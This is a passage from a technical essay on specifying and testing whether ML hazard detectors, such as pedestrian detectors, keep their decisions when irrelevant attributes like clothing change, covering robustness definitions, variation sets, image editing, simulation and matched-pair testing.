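| 0.70 | 0.55 | no | yes |
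| 0.52 | 0.48 | yes | no |

If clothing cannot change the score *s*(*x*) by more than δ, it cannot change the decision when the score is more than δ away from the threshold *t*. When the score is within δ of the threshold, this limit does not guarantee that the decision will stay the same.

If the scores are equal, the decisions agree at every threshold. If the scores differ, any threshold between them gives different decisions. This matters when a manufacturer changes the threshold in a software update, perhaps to reduce false alarms. The person who scores 0.70 in black and 0.55 with strips gets the same decision in both cases at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.6. A guarantee of equal scores therefore still holds after the update, unlike a guarantee about decisions at the old threshold.

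### Two-run properties

A tester can tell whether a detector has missed a pedestrian from one run and the correct answer, but needs two runs to tell whether clothing has changed the decision. Computer scientists call a property that can be judged one run at a time a trace property, and one that requires comparing runs a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a 2-safety property if two runs are always enough to expose a violation.

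No list of permitted and forbidden results for single runs can express the global requirement. Such a list would have to permit "hazard" for the woman in black, because a detector that always reports a hazard satisfies the requirement. It would also have to permit "no hazard" for the same woman in white, because a detector that never reports a hazard satisfies the requirement too. The list would then permit a detector that finds her in black and misses her in white, which the requirement forbids.

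Accuracy summarizes single runs, so it cannot express the requirement either. Suppose a tester photographs 1,000 people in black and again in a vest, and a detector is right on 99% of the 2,000 images, making 20 mistakes. If the mistakes are on both images of 10 people, clothing has changed no decisions, but if they are on one image each of 20 people, it has changed 20. Perfect accuracy would rule out such changes, because the correct answer is the same for both images of a person.

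The local requirement is a single-run property because *x* is fixed. The tester can run the detector on *x* once, record the decision and judge every other image in *V*(*x*) against it. Global properties have no fixed *x*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives as one reason why proving them takes much more computation. Seshia and colleagues had been more optimistic. They wrote that 2-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary ones, because two copies of the network can be joined into a single program that takes a pair of inputs.

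Ordinary road recordings almost never show the same person in two outfits, so a manufacturer could record millions of kilometres of driving and count every miss without observing a single flip.

### Equal error rates and flips

Ordinary recordings do let us compare the miss rates for people with and without vests. But equal rates would not show that vests make no difference, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the earlier case of ink markings and melanomas.

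Suppose a tester photographs 1,000 people twice, in the same place and light, once with a vest and once without. The detector misses 50 of them only in the vest and 50 others only without it:

| | Finds the person without a vest | Misses the person without a vest |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds the person in a vest** | 900 | 50 |
| **Misses the person in a vest** | 50 | 0 |

Both miss rates are 5%. But the vest has changed the decision for 100 people, so the flip rate is 10%.

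If the detector misses *b* people only in the vest and *c* people only without it, there are *b* + *c* flips, but the two miss counts differ by only |*b* − *c*|. So if the miss rates on the same people differ, there must be at least as many flips as the difference between the miss counts. Equal rates show only that *b* equals *c*, so when both rates are 5%, the number of flips can be anything from 0, if the detector misses the same 50 people both times, to 100, if it misses a completely different 50 each time.

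The fairness literature makes a similar distinction. Seshia and colleagues separate properties of a population from counterfactual fairness. Demographic parity, a population property, requires the probability of a given output to be independent of a sensitive attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about an individual would have been the same if that attribute had been different. Equal error rates are a population property, and the invariance requirement is a counterfactual one.

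Equal miss rates with and without vests are not enough, even for someone who cares only about the total number of casualties, because the balance depends on who is on the road. The 50 people whom the detector misses only in vests might be mostly crouching, and the 50 it misses only without vests might be mostly standing far away. The vest will then do much more harm at a roadworks site where people crouch, and the two miss rates will no longer be equal.

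### One-sided requirements

Since missing a pedestrian is much worse than a false alarm, a manufacturer might want to forbid only the misses that clothing causes. An obvious wording is that if the detector finds a person in one outfit, it must find the same person in every other:

if *D*(*x*) = 1, then *D*(*x*′) = 1, for every *x* in Ω and every *x*′ in *V*(*x*).

This is equivalent to requiring equal decisions, though it looks weaker. Suppose the detector finds a man in white and misses him in black. The requirement holds if we take the black image as *x* but fails if we take the white one. It must hold for both, because each image is in the other's variation set. Any flip therefore violates it, whichever outfit causes the miss.

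One way to make the requirement truly one-sided is to choose a reference outfit. If *x*₀ shows the person in plain black, the requirement becomes

if *D*(*x*₀) = 1, then *D*(*x*′) = 1 for every *x*′ in *V*(*x*₀).

Clothing may now help the detector but not hinder it. ADAC's test had this form, with the dummy without warning clothing as the reference. But a detector that misses everyone in black satisfies the requirement automatically. An outfit that makes people easy to detect is a stricter reference, because the condition *D*(*x*₀) = 1 then holds for more people.

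The other way is to apply the requirement only to inputs where the hazard is present. If changing an irrelevant attribute flips the detector's output on such an input, one of the two outputs must be a miss. The requirement doesn't cover false alarms, so it would still allow a car to brake for a person standing safely on the pavement when that person wears white but not otherwise. Similarly, it would forbid a detector from missing a melanoma because of a pen mark, but allow it to flag a harmless mole because of one.

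Research on certified robustness uses a similar idea. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the decision stays the same for all inputs within some distance, called the certified radius, of a given input. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, argues that many applications need certificates for only one class. In spam filtering, for example, attackers only try to make spam look like harmless email. Pfrommer's network therefore gives certificates only for inputs it assigns to the sensitive class, such as spam. The radius grows with the network's confidence and shrinks with the steepness of its score around the input.

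This guarantee is one-sided because the radius varies between inputs. An image that barely reaches the threshold may lie within the large radius of a confident detection, while its own radius is too small to include that detection. If every detected input had the same radius, no undetected input could lie within that distance of a detected one, and the guarantee would apply in both directions. Asymmetric certificates have the right emphasis for road safety, but they have two limitations. They measure distance in the input's numerical values, so a change of coat may fall far outside the radius, and they provide no guarantee for a pedestrian whom the detector already misses.

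### Small pixel changes

Most work on robustness concerns small changes to pixels rather than changes of clothing. Global robustness requires the same decision for any two inputs less than some small distance apart. No detector that reports a hazard for some inputs and not for others can satisfy this exactly if the images in between also count as inputs.

Suppose the detector reports a hazard in a photograph of a person on a crossing, but not in a photograph of the same crossing empty. Brightness values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255. If every value in the first photograph is moved one level at a time towards its value in the second, the two images are identical after at most 255 steps. The detector's decision must therefore change at some step, between two images that differ by no more than one level anywhere.

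If the score is continuous, with no sudden jumps, it has to pass through the threshold to get from one side to the other. The unavoidable flips then occur where the score is close to the threshold and the detector is unsure. Researchers have therefore exempted such inputs in several ways. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra answer for inputs that the network cannot certify. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the requirement only where the score of the chosen class exceeds that of the runner-up by a set margin, and looks for the smallest margin at which the requirement holds.

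*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires two close inputs to get the same class whenever the network is confident about at least one of them. In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues found that even networks that seem secure could fail this requirement, and proposed a weaker version that applies only when the network is confident about both inputs.

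The choice matters for a hazard detector. Suppose the score is a probability, the threshold is 0.5, and a decision counts as confident above 90%. We can apply both definitions to changes of clothing:

| Score in black | Score with strips | Confident about at least one (2024) | Confident about both (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | violation | exempt |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | exempt | exempt |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | violation | violation |

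In every row, the strips make the car miss the person. The 2026 version exempts the first pair because "no hazard" has a confidence of only 55%. Athavale and colleagues defend this exemption for settings where people inspect uncertain cases or postpone the decision. A hospital can pass an uncertain scan to a radiologist, but a car approaching a crossing has no time for this. The car could brake whenever its detector is not confident that the road is clear, but this would cause more false alarms. A detector that is never confident would satisfy both versions without being useful, so a claim that a detector satisfies either version should state what share of the inputs is exempt.

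A requirement about clothing alone does not need the exemption, because no sequence of clothing changes can turn a person into an empty road, whereas a sequence of small pixel changes can. The images of one person in different outfits form a closed class, so the detector can output "hazard" for all of them and "no hazard" for every image of an empty road.

Two things can bring the problem back. One is a tolerance for small differences in the rest of the image, as in the 2024 paper's general definition of global fairness, which lets the other features differ slightly when the sensitive attribute changes. Each change of outfit could then also fade the person slightly, until the person disappeared. The other is an overlap between classes. On a completely dark road, a person in black may produce the same image as an empty road. The detector has to give both scenes the same answer, and invariance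 requires that answer for the same person in white too. Either the car misses the person in white or it brakes for the empty road. The manufacturer therefore has to limit the operating domain to conditions in which the sensors can register the person in every outfit.

### The sensitivity requirement

A detector that never reports a hazard satisfies every requirement so far. Its decision and score are the same for all outfits, its flip rate is zero, and its miss rates with and without a vest are equal, at 100%. A detector that always reports a hazard also satisfies them. In the IIHS test, the Honda came close to never reporting a hazard on the unlit road with low beams.

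Something has to rule out these detectors. It is not enough to require that the detector sometimes gives each answer, because finding one person on one crossing would satisfy that. The requirement has to cover every case in the domain. Let *x* be an input with a person in the car's path, and *x*° the same scene without the person. The sensitivity requirement is

*D*(*x*) = 1 and *D*(*x*°) = 0 for every such pair in Ω.

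A weaker version, *D*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*x*°), would mirror the invariance requirement more closely, but a detector that braked for empty roads and drove on towards people would satisfy it. Salay and Czarnecki's concept of an equivariant covers both kinds of requirement. An equivariant pairs a change *g* to the input with a change *g*′ to the output, such that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g*′(*F*(*I*)). If *g* changes the person's clothing, *g*′ leaves the decision the same, whereas if *g* adds or removes the person, *g*′ swaps the two answers.

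If the detector is right about one image of a woman on a crossing, invariance makes it right about her in every outfit, and even the weaker version of sensitivity makes it right about the same crossing when it is empty. The two requirements can also conflict, because a detector trained to ignore some kind of change may stop responding to similar changes that matter.

### Excessive invariance

Research on robustness long concentrated on networks that change their answers after tiny, meaningless alterations. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the opposite fault by looking for alterations that should change a network's answer but do not. They call an alteration semantic if an ideal judge would change the label, and a nuisance if the judge would keep it.

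To find them, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains the class scores and, separately, all the remaining information about the image, which the classifier doesn't use to decide. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining information from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, about the same as that of well-known networks of the time. Using a different method, they found the same fault in a standard network that cannot run backwards.

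Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault largely to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but does not reward it for using the rest. These images show that a network can classify ordinary photographs well while ignoring most of what a person would use to tell the classes apart. Because an algorithm constructed the images, they do not show how often a camera would record one.

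In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed that training for robustness can make this worse. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the range from black to white. The researchers altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits, and asked 40 people to label the results.

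For 88% of the handmade images, at least 70% of the people labelling the image agreed on a new digit. The network mostly still gave the original digit, and agreed with the human labels on only 12% of these images. It agreed on 63% of the automatically made images, where fewer alterations had succeeded. The proof was mathematically correct, but the inputs it covered included images of other digits, for which the original answer was wrong.

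This trade-off comes partly from measuring similarity by pixels. Changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while a slightly thicker pen changes many pixels without changing the digit. If the permitted distance is small, the network may still react to the thicker pen, and if it is large, the network has to ignore the change from 3 to 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task. Requirements based on clothing avoid pixel distance, but they too can force the detector to ignore a change that matters if the variation set contains an image that no longer shows the hazard.

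Networks trained to withstand larger pixel changes agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, but the networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network. The main experiments covered only MNIST, because no network at the time was robust to large changes on harder image collections.

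### Invariance training on graphs

In the digit experiments, people had to judge whether the correct answer had changed. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses a task in which this can be determined mathematically. Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible cable route between them, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of routes that connects all the towns. A neural network has to predict whether each route belongs to the tree.

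Dong and Qin used three kinds of edit:

- They attached a second group of towns by a single route. This creates no loop through the original towns, so the correct answer for every original route stays the same.
- They attached a second group by two routes. This creates a loop through old and new towns, and the most expensive route in the loop drops out of the tree. They kept only cases in which this was one of the original routes.
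- They attached nothing but lowered the cost of an unused original route until it entered the tree and replaced another.

The researchers trained a network the ordinary way and with seven versions of invariance training, which taught it to keep its predictions for the original routes when a single-route attachment appeared. Each figure below averages three training runs on graphs of 16 towns with 16 more attached. A response means the network changed its prediction for at least one route whose correct answer had changed, even if the new prediction was wrong.

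| | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a single-route attachment wrongly changed a prediction | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Response to a two-route attachment | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Response to a lower cost inside the original graph | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |
| Accuracy on unedited graphs (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.9984 | 0.9981–0.9987 |

Invariance training reduced the unwanted changes, but it also made the network miss many attachments that mattered. Checking only accuracy and unwanted changes would have shown a clear improvement. A sensitivity test would also have missed the loss if it had only lowered costs inside the original graph. Dong and Qin attribute the loss to training examples in which every attachment was harmless, so that responding less to attachments was one way to satisfy the training objective. They did not identify the mechanism inside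 the network.

The loss can be avoided for this task. Dong and Qin ran the ordinarily trained network separately on each block of the graph, where a block is a part that stays connected if any one town is removed. A single-route attachment cannot affect the original blocks, so the unwanted changes disappeared, while the response to two-route attachments was 98.1%. But this method requires knowing how the task divides into independent parts, and nobody has a comparable division for photographs of roads.

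Dong and Qin acknowledge that the two sensitivity tests differ in more than whether they attach something. For example, the two connecting routes were unusually cheap, and the researchers selected the cases by their effect. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of test changed the verdict, but not which difference was responsible.

The result is a warning about how to evaluate hazard detectors, but it doesn't estimate how much sensitivity they would lose, because the experiment used artificial graphs and no hazards. Suppose a manufacturer trains its detector on pairs of images that show a pedestrian with and without reflective strips, where the correct answer is the same for both. The detector might learn to recognise people despite the strips, or it might learn to ignore bright reflective shapes altogether. In that case, it could miss a road worker on a dark road, where the worker's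 strips are almost all the camera can see.

A sensitivity test that adds a person in a plain coat to a lit street might not reveal this. A closer equivalent of the two-route attachment compares an empty dark road with the same road with a worker in full reflective clothing standing on it. The detector should report a hazard only in the second image, even though most of the visible difference is the reflective material that it learned to ignore.

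## Defining the inputs that differ only in the attribute

Every form of the invariance requirement relies on the variation set *V*(*x*), the images of the same person in the same place and light but in other clothes. A computer needs a rule for deciding whether an image belongs to this set, or at least a procedure for producing its members. No formula turns a photograph of a black coat into the photograph the camera would have taken of a white one, because the new pixels depend on the cloth, its folds, the lamps and the camera. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, write requirements for image detectors in terms of exact transformations. They give a pedestrian's change of clothes as an example of a change nobody can express this way, and leave it to future work.

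Testers therefore use a substitute set that they can construct. It may leave out real outfits, or it may include images that no camera would record or in which the person has disappeared, and many substitutes do both.

### Formulas for the whole image

Some changes do have a formula. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built a tool called Semantify-NN for changes of hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. It adds a layer in front of the detector that carries out the change. For brightness and contrast, the construction works as follows:

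1. Take one photograph and treat its pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as constants.
2. Write each new pixel value as *z* = (1 + *c*) × *x* + *b*, where *x* is the old value, *b* the change in brightness and *c* the change in contrast. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.
3. Rewrite this cut-off as ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(*z* − 1). ReLU is a function that most image networks already use, and it replaces negative numbers with zero.
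4. Attach the result to the detector as an extra first layer. The combined network takes only *b* and *c* as its inputs, and its output is the detector's score for the altered photograph.
5. Choose a range for *b* and *c* and give the combined network to an existing verification program.

With *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. The variation set contains every image the layer can produce from the permitted values of *b* and *c*.

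Letting each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values it can reach would be simpler, but the resulting set is far too large because it includes speckled images in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions. For a network that classifies traffic signs, Mohapatra and colleagues could verify hue shifts of only 0.09 on average with separate pixel ranges, on a scale where 6 is a full turn of the colour wheel. With the added layer, and with the range of hues split into smaller pieces, they reached an average of 2.31. A search over a grid of hues first found a wrong answer at 2.39 on average, so the verified range could not have been much larger.

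The formulas are exact, but they describe changes to the whole image rather than to one object in it, such as a pedestrian's coat. A brightness shift alters the road, the sky and the pedestrian together. A hue shift leaves black, white and grey pixels unchanged because their saturation is zero, so it cannot turn a black coat into a white one.

### Edits to one object

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, restrict the change to one object, such as the hair or the face. A segmentation program, which assigns each pixel to an object, first marks that object's pixels. A formula then mixes a single new colour into those pixels, at the same intensity for all of them, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Toledo and colleagues write this formula as a small network in front of the one being checked, much as Semantify-NN does.

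Their example was a network that classifies faces by gender, whose answer should not depend on skin or hair colour. They allowed any hair colour but limited faces to estimated human skin tones, and they capped the intensity so that the face or hair would not become a flat patch of colour. They generated requirements from 8,417 photographs in less than 30 minutes and found violations for 5% to 6% of them.

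The method depends on accurate segmentation. If the program marks part of the background as hair, the edited image will include a change that hair colour could not cause, and a tester may report a fault that does not exist. Toledo and colleagues warn that in a proof the same mistake gives a false guarantee. The tint also covers only some of the ways an attribute can vary. Applied to a pedestrian's jacket, it would give the same jacket in red or green, with the same folds and outline. It could not add a reflective strip, because a strip changes only some of the jacket's pixels. A tester could segment the places where strips normally go, but would then have to decide how bright to make the strips.

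### Moving through a generative model

A generative model is a program that learns from many photographs to produce new ones. It builds each image from a list of numbers called a latent code, and researchers can often find directions in the space of codes that change one recognisable feature, such as the angle of a face. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses these directions to define variation sets. Its framework, AuditAI, takes an image's code, lets the numbers for one feature vary by up to ε, and keeps the rest fixed.

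AuditAI calls each requirement a unit test, after the small checks that programmers write for individual parts of a program. In one pair of tests, the classifier must detect whether a person is wearing glasses as the pose or expression changes. In another, it must detect whether there is vegetation on a tower as the clouds or brightness change. The chest X-ray tests, which cover pneumonia, oedema and fractures, vary the image within a diagnosis rather than along a named nuisance attribute, so a failure does not show which attribute caused it.

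The classifier and the generative model share an encoder, which turns an image into its code. A verifier then has to examine only the layers after the encoder and doesn't need to describe the set in pixels. But the classifier must be trained together with the generative model, so a manufacturer could not simply apply the method to a finished detector.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested how far they could move the code. They showed people pairs of X-rays, one real and one generated, and asked which was real, collecting 2,000 judgements for each range of ε. For ε up to 1.0, people were right about half the time, no better than guessing. From 4.0 upwards, they were right more than 70% of the time, so the researchers advise against reporting results for changes that large.

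This shows that the images look real, but a realistic X-ray can still show a different diagnosis. The researchers also tested a separate pneumonia detector on generated images. Its accuracy fell from 85% at ε = 0.5 to 75% at ε = 2.0. It is unclear from these figures whether the disease became less clear in some images or the detector made more mistakes on them.

A generative model also learns which features occur together. If most people in reflective vests in its training photographs are standing beside traffic cones, moving an image along the direction for "vest" may also add cones. Outfits missing from the photographs will probably be missing from the variation set too, and those may be the ones the detector fails on.

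### Recognising the attribute inside the network

Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoided generating images. They examined an Audi network that calculates from camera images where a car should drive next. They wanted to prove, for example, that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "The road bends to the right" has no definition in pixels either, so they trained a second, smaller network to recognise it from labelled examples. The second network's inputs are the values of neurons near the end of Audi's network.

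The set then consists of all combinations of neuron values for which the recogniser outputs yes, and the proof only has to cover the last layers. Many of these combinations would never occur on a real road, so the researchers restricted the set to the region of values that the training images had produced. Their proof holds only while a monitor in the car confirms that the values stay in that region. If the recogniser misses some right-hand bends, the proof does not cover them, and only a statistical guarantee remains.

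For some attributes, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes, the recogniser did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that late layers tend to drop information the output does not need. This is a problem for testing invariance, because if a pedestrian detector really does ignore clothing, its late layers may contain no trace of it, which would make the recogniser impossible to train. However, a failed attempt would not prove invariance, because more examples or an earlier layer might have given a better result.

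The method also does not produce matched pairs, because a recogniser can separate images with reflective strips from images without them but cannot identify which two show the same person at the same spot. It is therefore suited to statements about single images, such as "no image of a person in strips leads to a miss". Such statements need a second recogniser to detect the person.

### Substituting words

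For detectors that read text, testers can write the variation set as a list of interchangeable words. For example, if a program flags messages to an emergency service that describe a medical danger, its decision about "My father has chest pain" should probably stay the same when "neighbour" replaces "father". A message with 5 replaceable words and 4 alternatives for each has 5⁵ = 3,125 versions, including the original. A computer can try these one by one, but a message with 20 such words has about 95 trillion versions.

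The list is exact, but a word usually conveys more than one attribute. Replacing "father" with "son" also changes the patient's likely age, which does affect the danger of chest pain. Replacing "father" with "mother" but leaving "his beard" in the message produces a text that nobody would write. Veitch and colleagues avoided such problems by altering only "the" and "a", but testing such an artificial attribute reveals little about names or dialects.

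### Simulated scenes and real ones

In a simulator, the tester can replace only the garment and keep the rest of the scene, including position, pose and lighting, exactly the same. The simulator then computes the new pixels by tracing the path of the light. *ISETHDR* (2024) describes a simulator for night driving with 30 pedestrian models, calibrated light spectra for street lamps and headlamps, and adjustable beam angles. *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024) starts from a daytime photograph, estimates the shapes, materials and lamps in it, and calculates how the scene would look at night in the car's own headlights.

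The result is only as accurate as the model of each material. Many simulators treat a shiny surface as a mass of tiny mirrors, so light that arrives at 45° leaves mainly at 45° on the other side, away from the car. Retroreflective tape sends light back towards the lamp. *The Minimal Retroreflective Microfacet Model* (Portsmouth, Raab and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this behaviour with a single substitution. Before applying the usual formula, it replaces the viewing direction with its mirror image about the line perpendicular to the surface, which makes the bright peak point back at the lamp.

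They call their model empirical because it imitates how real tape reflects light without following the repeated reflections inside the tape's glass beads or tiny prisms. They report a good match with measured materials and note that earlier research paid relatively little attention to retroreflection. Some current simulators still lack it. *VisionSIM* (2026) had to recreate a stop sign by manually giving it an extremely high albedo, the share of light that a surface reflects. An ordinary surface with a high albedo scatters light in every direction, so the sign would look bright from places where a real one looks dull.

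Repeating a test with real garments, as IIHS and ADAC did, requires no model of the material. This method comes closest to the real variation set, but it covers only the few garments the testers bought. Other things can also change between runs, such as the car's exact path, the dampness of the road or, in ADAC's child test, perhaps the school bag.

### How large a change may be

A formula with an adjustable strength also needs a limit, since enough added noise hides any pedestrian. Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a detector should tolerate whatever a human observer tolerates. At first, they estimated this limit with a visibility metric instead of testing people. The metric is a program that estimates whether a person would notice the difference between two images, and they searched for the strongest noise that the metric classed as invisible. For one street scene, the limit was a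 variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a standard deviation of 0.26, about a quarter of the distance from black to white. Most people would surely see that, so the metric is a doubtful substitute for an observer.

Two years later, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) reported the measurements, from about 2,000 people. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including blur, frost and noise. They used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind, and five people judged every image. They expressed the size of each change on a common scale from 0 to 1, based on how much of the original's visual information survived, then looked for the point at which people recognised cars significantly less often than in the originals.

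People tolerated blur up to 0.98 on this scale, but random colour changes only up to 0.48. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on a collection of very small ones. A limit measured on one kind of image therefore does not apply to another, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with its own camera.

Human limits are also a questionable standard for emergency braking. A driver may fail to see a person in black on an unlit road, but the person is still in danger, and a car with radar might be able to stop. The human range is better treated as a minimum. It is hard to apply to clothing at all, because outfits do not lie on a single scale from weak to strong. A manufacturer can instead list the garments people wear in the operating domain, including all standard workwear, and state how much reflective material each has and where.

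### Checking an edited image

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, can now alter a photograph by following a written instruction such as "add reflective strips to the jacket". This makes matched pairs easy to produce, but somebody has to check that the image is realistic, that the person is still there, and that nothing else has changed.

In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used two rule-based programs and four generative editors to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 daytime photographs taken from a car. They then used three AI models that can interpret images to check whether the new condition was convincing and whether the objects and their positions had stayed the same. Images from the best generative editor passed about 3.6 times as often as those from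 the best rule-based program. Fog was the easiest condition, while night remained difficult, which is a problem for tests of night-time braking.

The judges also rejected some genuine photographs, and for most conditions they accepted the leading editors' images at least as often as real ones. This suggests they were partly judging how typical an image looked. Ruck and colleagues used a second method, comparing numerical summaries of the edited and real images, but they had not yet compared either method with human judgements.

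Work on counterfactual images offers more specific checks. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) measures the damage done by the editing process itself by comparing the original with the output when the editor is given no change to make. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reverses the edit and compares the result with the original. If an editor adds strips and then removes them, the image should still show the same person in the same pose. Both also use a separate classifier to confirm that the intended attribute has changed, but that classifier may have learned a shortcut, such as recognising workwear by nearby traffic cones.

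*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) checks whether the subject has survived the edit by comparing faces before and after, and by counting the images in which an ordinary face detector no longer finds a face. For pedestrian images, it is safer to ask people whether the person is still there, or to compare the person's outline with the original, than to rely on a second pedestrian detector. If that detector also fails on reflective strips, the tester will discard as "damaged" the images that reveal the fault.

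An overall similarity score is a poor way to detect unwanted changes. Suppose strips brighten 1,000 pixels of a one-megapixel image by 0.9 each. The average change is 0.0009. Brightening the whole image by a barely visible 0.01 gives an average change about eleven times as large. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) makes the same criticism of two more refined scores, SSIM and LPIPS, and adds that neither extreme is good, since a perfect score means the editor did nothing.

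*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks the location of the change instead. A segmentation program marks the region that the edit should affect, and the edit passes only if enough changes inside the region and little changes outside it. This would catch a traffic cone that appeared beside the pedestrian, but not a change in the wrong attribute within the region, such as a jacket that had become wider as well as reflective.

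### Reflective strips under headlights

Even the check on location can give the wrong answer for retroreflective clothing. Very bright strips may cause glare around the person, and a camera with automatic exposure may darken the rest of the picture. The clothing causes these effects, so the edited image should include any that the camera would have recorded if the person had worn strips. An edit that changes only the jacket's pixels would omit them and still pass the check, while an accurate image might fail.

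The strips' brightness also changes as the car approaches. If the headlamps are 0.7 m above the road and the camera is 1.3 m above it, the directions from the strip to the lamp and to the camera differ by about 0.9° at 40 m and 3.4° at 10 m. The tape reflects most of the light back toward the lamp, so the camera receives a different share of it at each distance.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
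|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | a picture that is lighter or darker overall | the shape and position of the strips, and the contrast between them and the dark cloth |
| Image editor | strips in plausible places, perhaps with a plausible glow | the correct amount of light for this lamp, tape and distance; a consistent change as the car approaches |
| Simulator with a retroreflective material | the dependence on the angles between lamp, tape and camera; the change with distance | dirt, wear and folds, unless somebody models them; any peculiarity of the real camera that the simulator lacks |
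| Real garment on a mannequin | the full effect on this car's sensors, including glare and exposure | other garments, bodies and poses; exact repetition of the same run |

A brightness shift could not test the IIHS researchers' idea that the strips break up the human form, because it adds no strips. Editing strips onto the limbs and joints could test it roughly, and a simulator could also vary the strips' brightness while keeping their positions fixed.

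A tester who wants thousands of edited images can first check the editor against a few real garments. The tester photographs a mannequin in black clothing, then photographs it from the same spot with strips added. The editor is then used to add strips to the first photograph, and the tester compares the result with the second, both in appearance and in the detector's scores. If the detector misses the mannequin in the real strips but finds it in the edited ones, the editor has left out whatever causes the failure.

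## Testing with matched pairs

To test whether a detector ignores clothing, a tester can show it the same person at the same spot in two outfits and compare the decisions. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It is useful when testers don't know the correct output but do know how two outputs should be related. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a database search. The tester may not know how many records the search should return, but loosening one of the search conditions should not reduce that number.

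For clothing, the two decisions should be equal. The tester doesn't need a label for whether the image contains a pedestrian, so they can start from any street photograph.

Christakis and colleagues designed a language, Nomos, for writing such tests. Each test states a condition on the inputs, the code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. A test for clothing would take an image, make a copy with different clothes, check that the person is still visible, run the detector on both images and check that the decisions match. The software then generates inputs and collects violations automatically.

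### The procedure

A full test with matched pairs has six steps:

1. Choose the attribute and list its values. For clothing, the list might contain plain black, plain white, a reflective vest and the standard workwear of each trade.
2. Find a reference condition in which the detector succeeds, as ADAC did with its dummy without warning clothing. The Honda in the IIHS test had no such reference on the unlit road with low beams.
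3. Change the clothing and nothing else.
4. Count the flips in each direction, meaning the pairs in which the new outfit makes the detector miss the person and those in which it makes the detector find the person. The total alone doesn't reveal whether the outfit helps or harms.
5. Repeat the runs in both conditions, including the reference.
6. Add controls in which the hazard changes, such as the same road without the dummy, to test the sensitivity requirement.

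Step 5 matters most on a test track, because a car does not drive in exactly the same way twice, whereas a program that examines a stored image normally gives the same answer every time. Suppose a car stops in 80% of runs whatever the dummy wears. If each pair consists of one run with the dummy in black and one with it in reflective strips, the results will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, although clothing has no effect. On average, the car will stop only for black in half of these differing pairs and only for the strips in the other half, so a strong imbalance suggests a real effect. The tester can also measure how often results differ by chance by dressing the dummy in black for both runs of a pair.

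A tester can remove much of this noise in a simulator. Christakis and colleagues tested a program that lands a simulated spacecraft whose engines behave partly at random. They ran ten landings from a normal start and ten from an easier one, using the same random numbers for both so that chance could not make the easier landings harder.

In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reports repeated runs, supervised by the US road safety agency NHTSA, with eleven cars of model year 2020. Each car approached a mannequin at 40 km/h. In some runs the mannequin crossed the road, and in others it stood or walked ahead of the car with its back turned. The testers recorded whether the car gave a collision warning.

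By day, one car gave no warning in the six runs where the mannequin crossed, but warned in all six of the other runs. Six warnings can be distributed over twelve runs in 924 ways, and only two of these put all the warnings in one group. If crossing made no difference, a split this extreme would therefore occur by chance about 0.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Hsu concludes that the car responded differently to the two situations.

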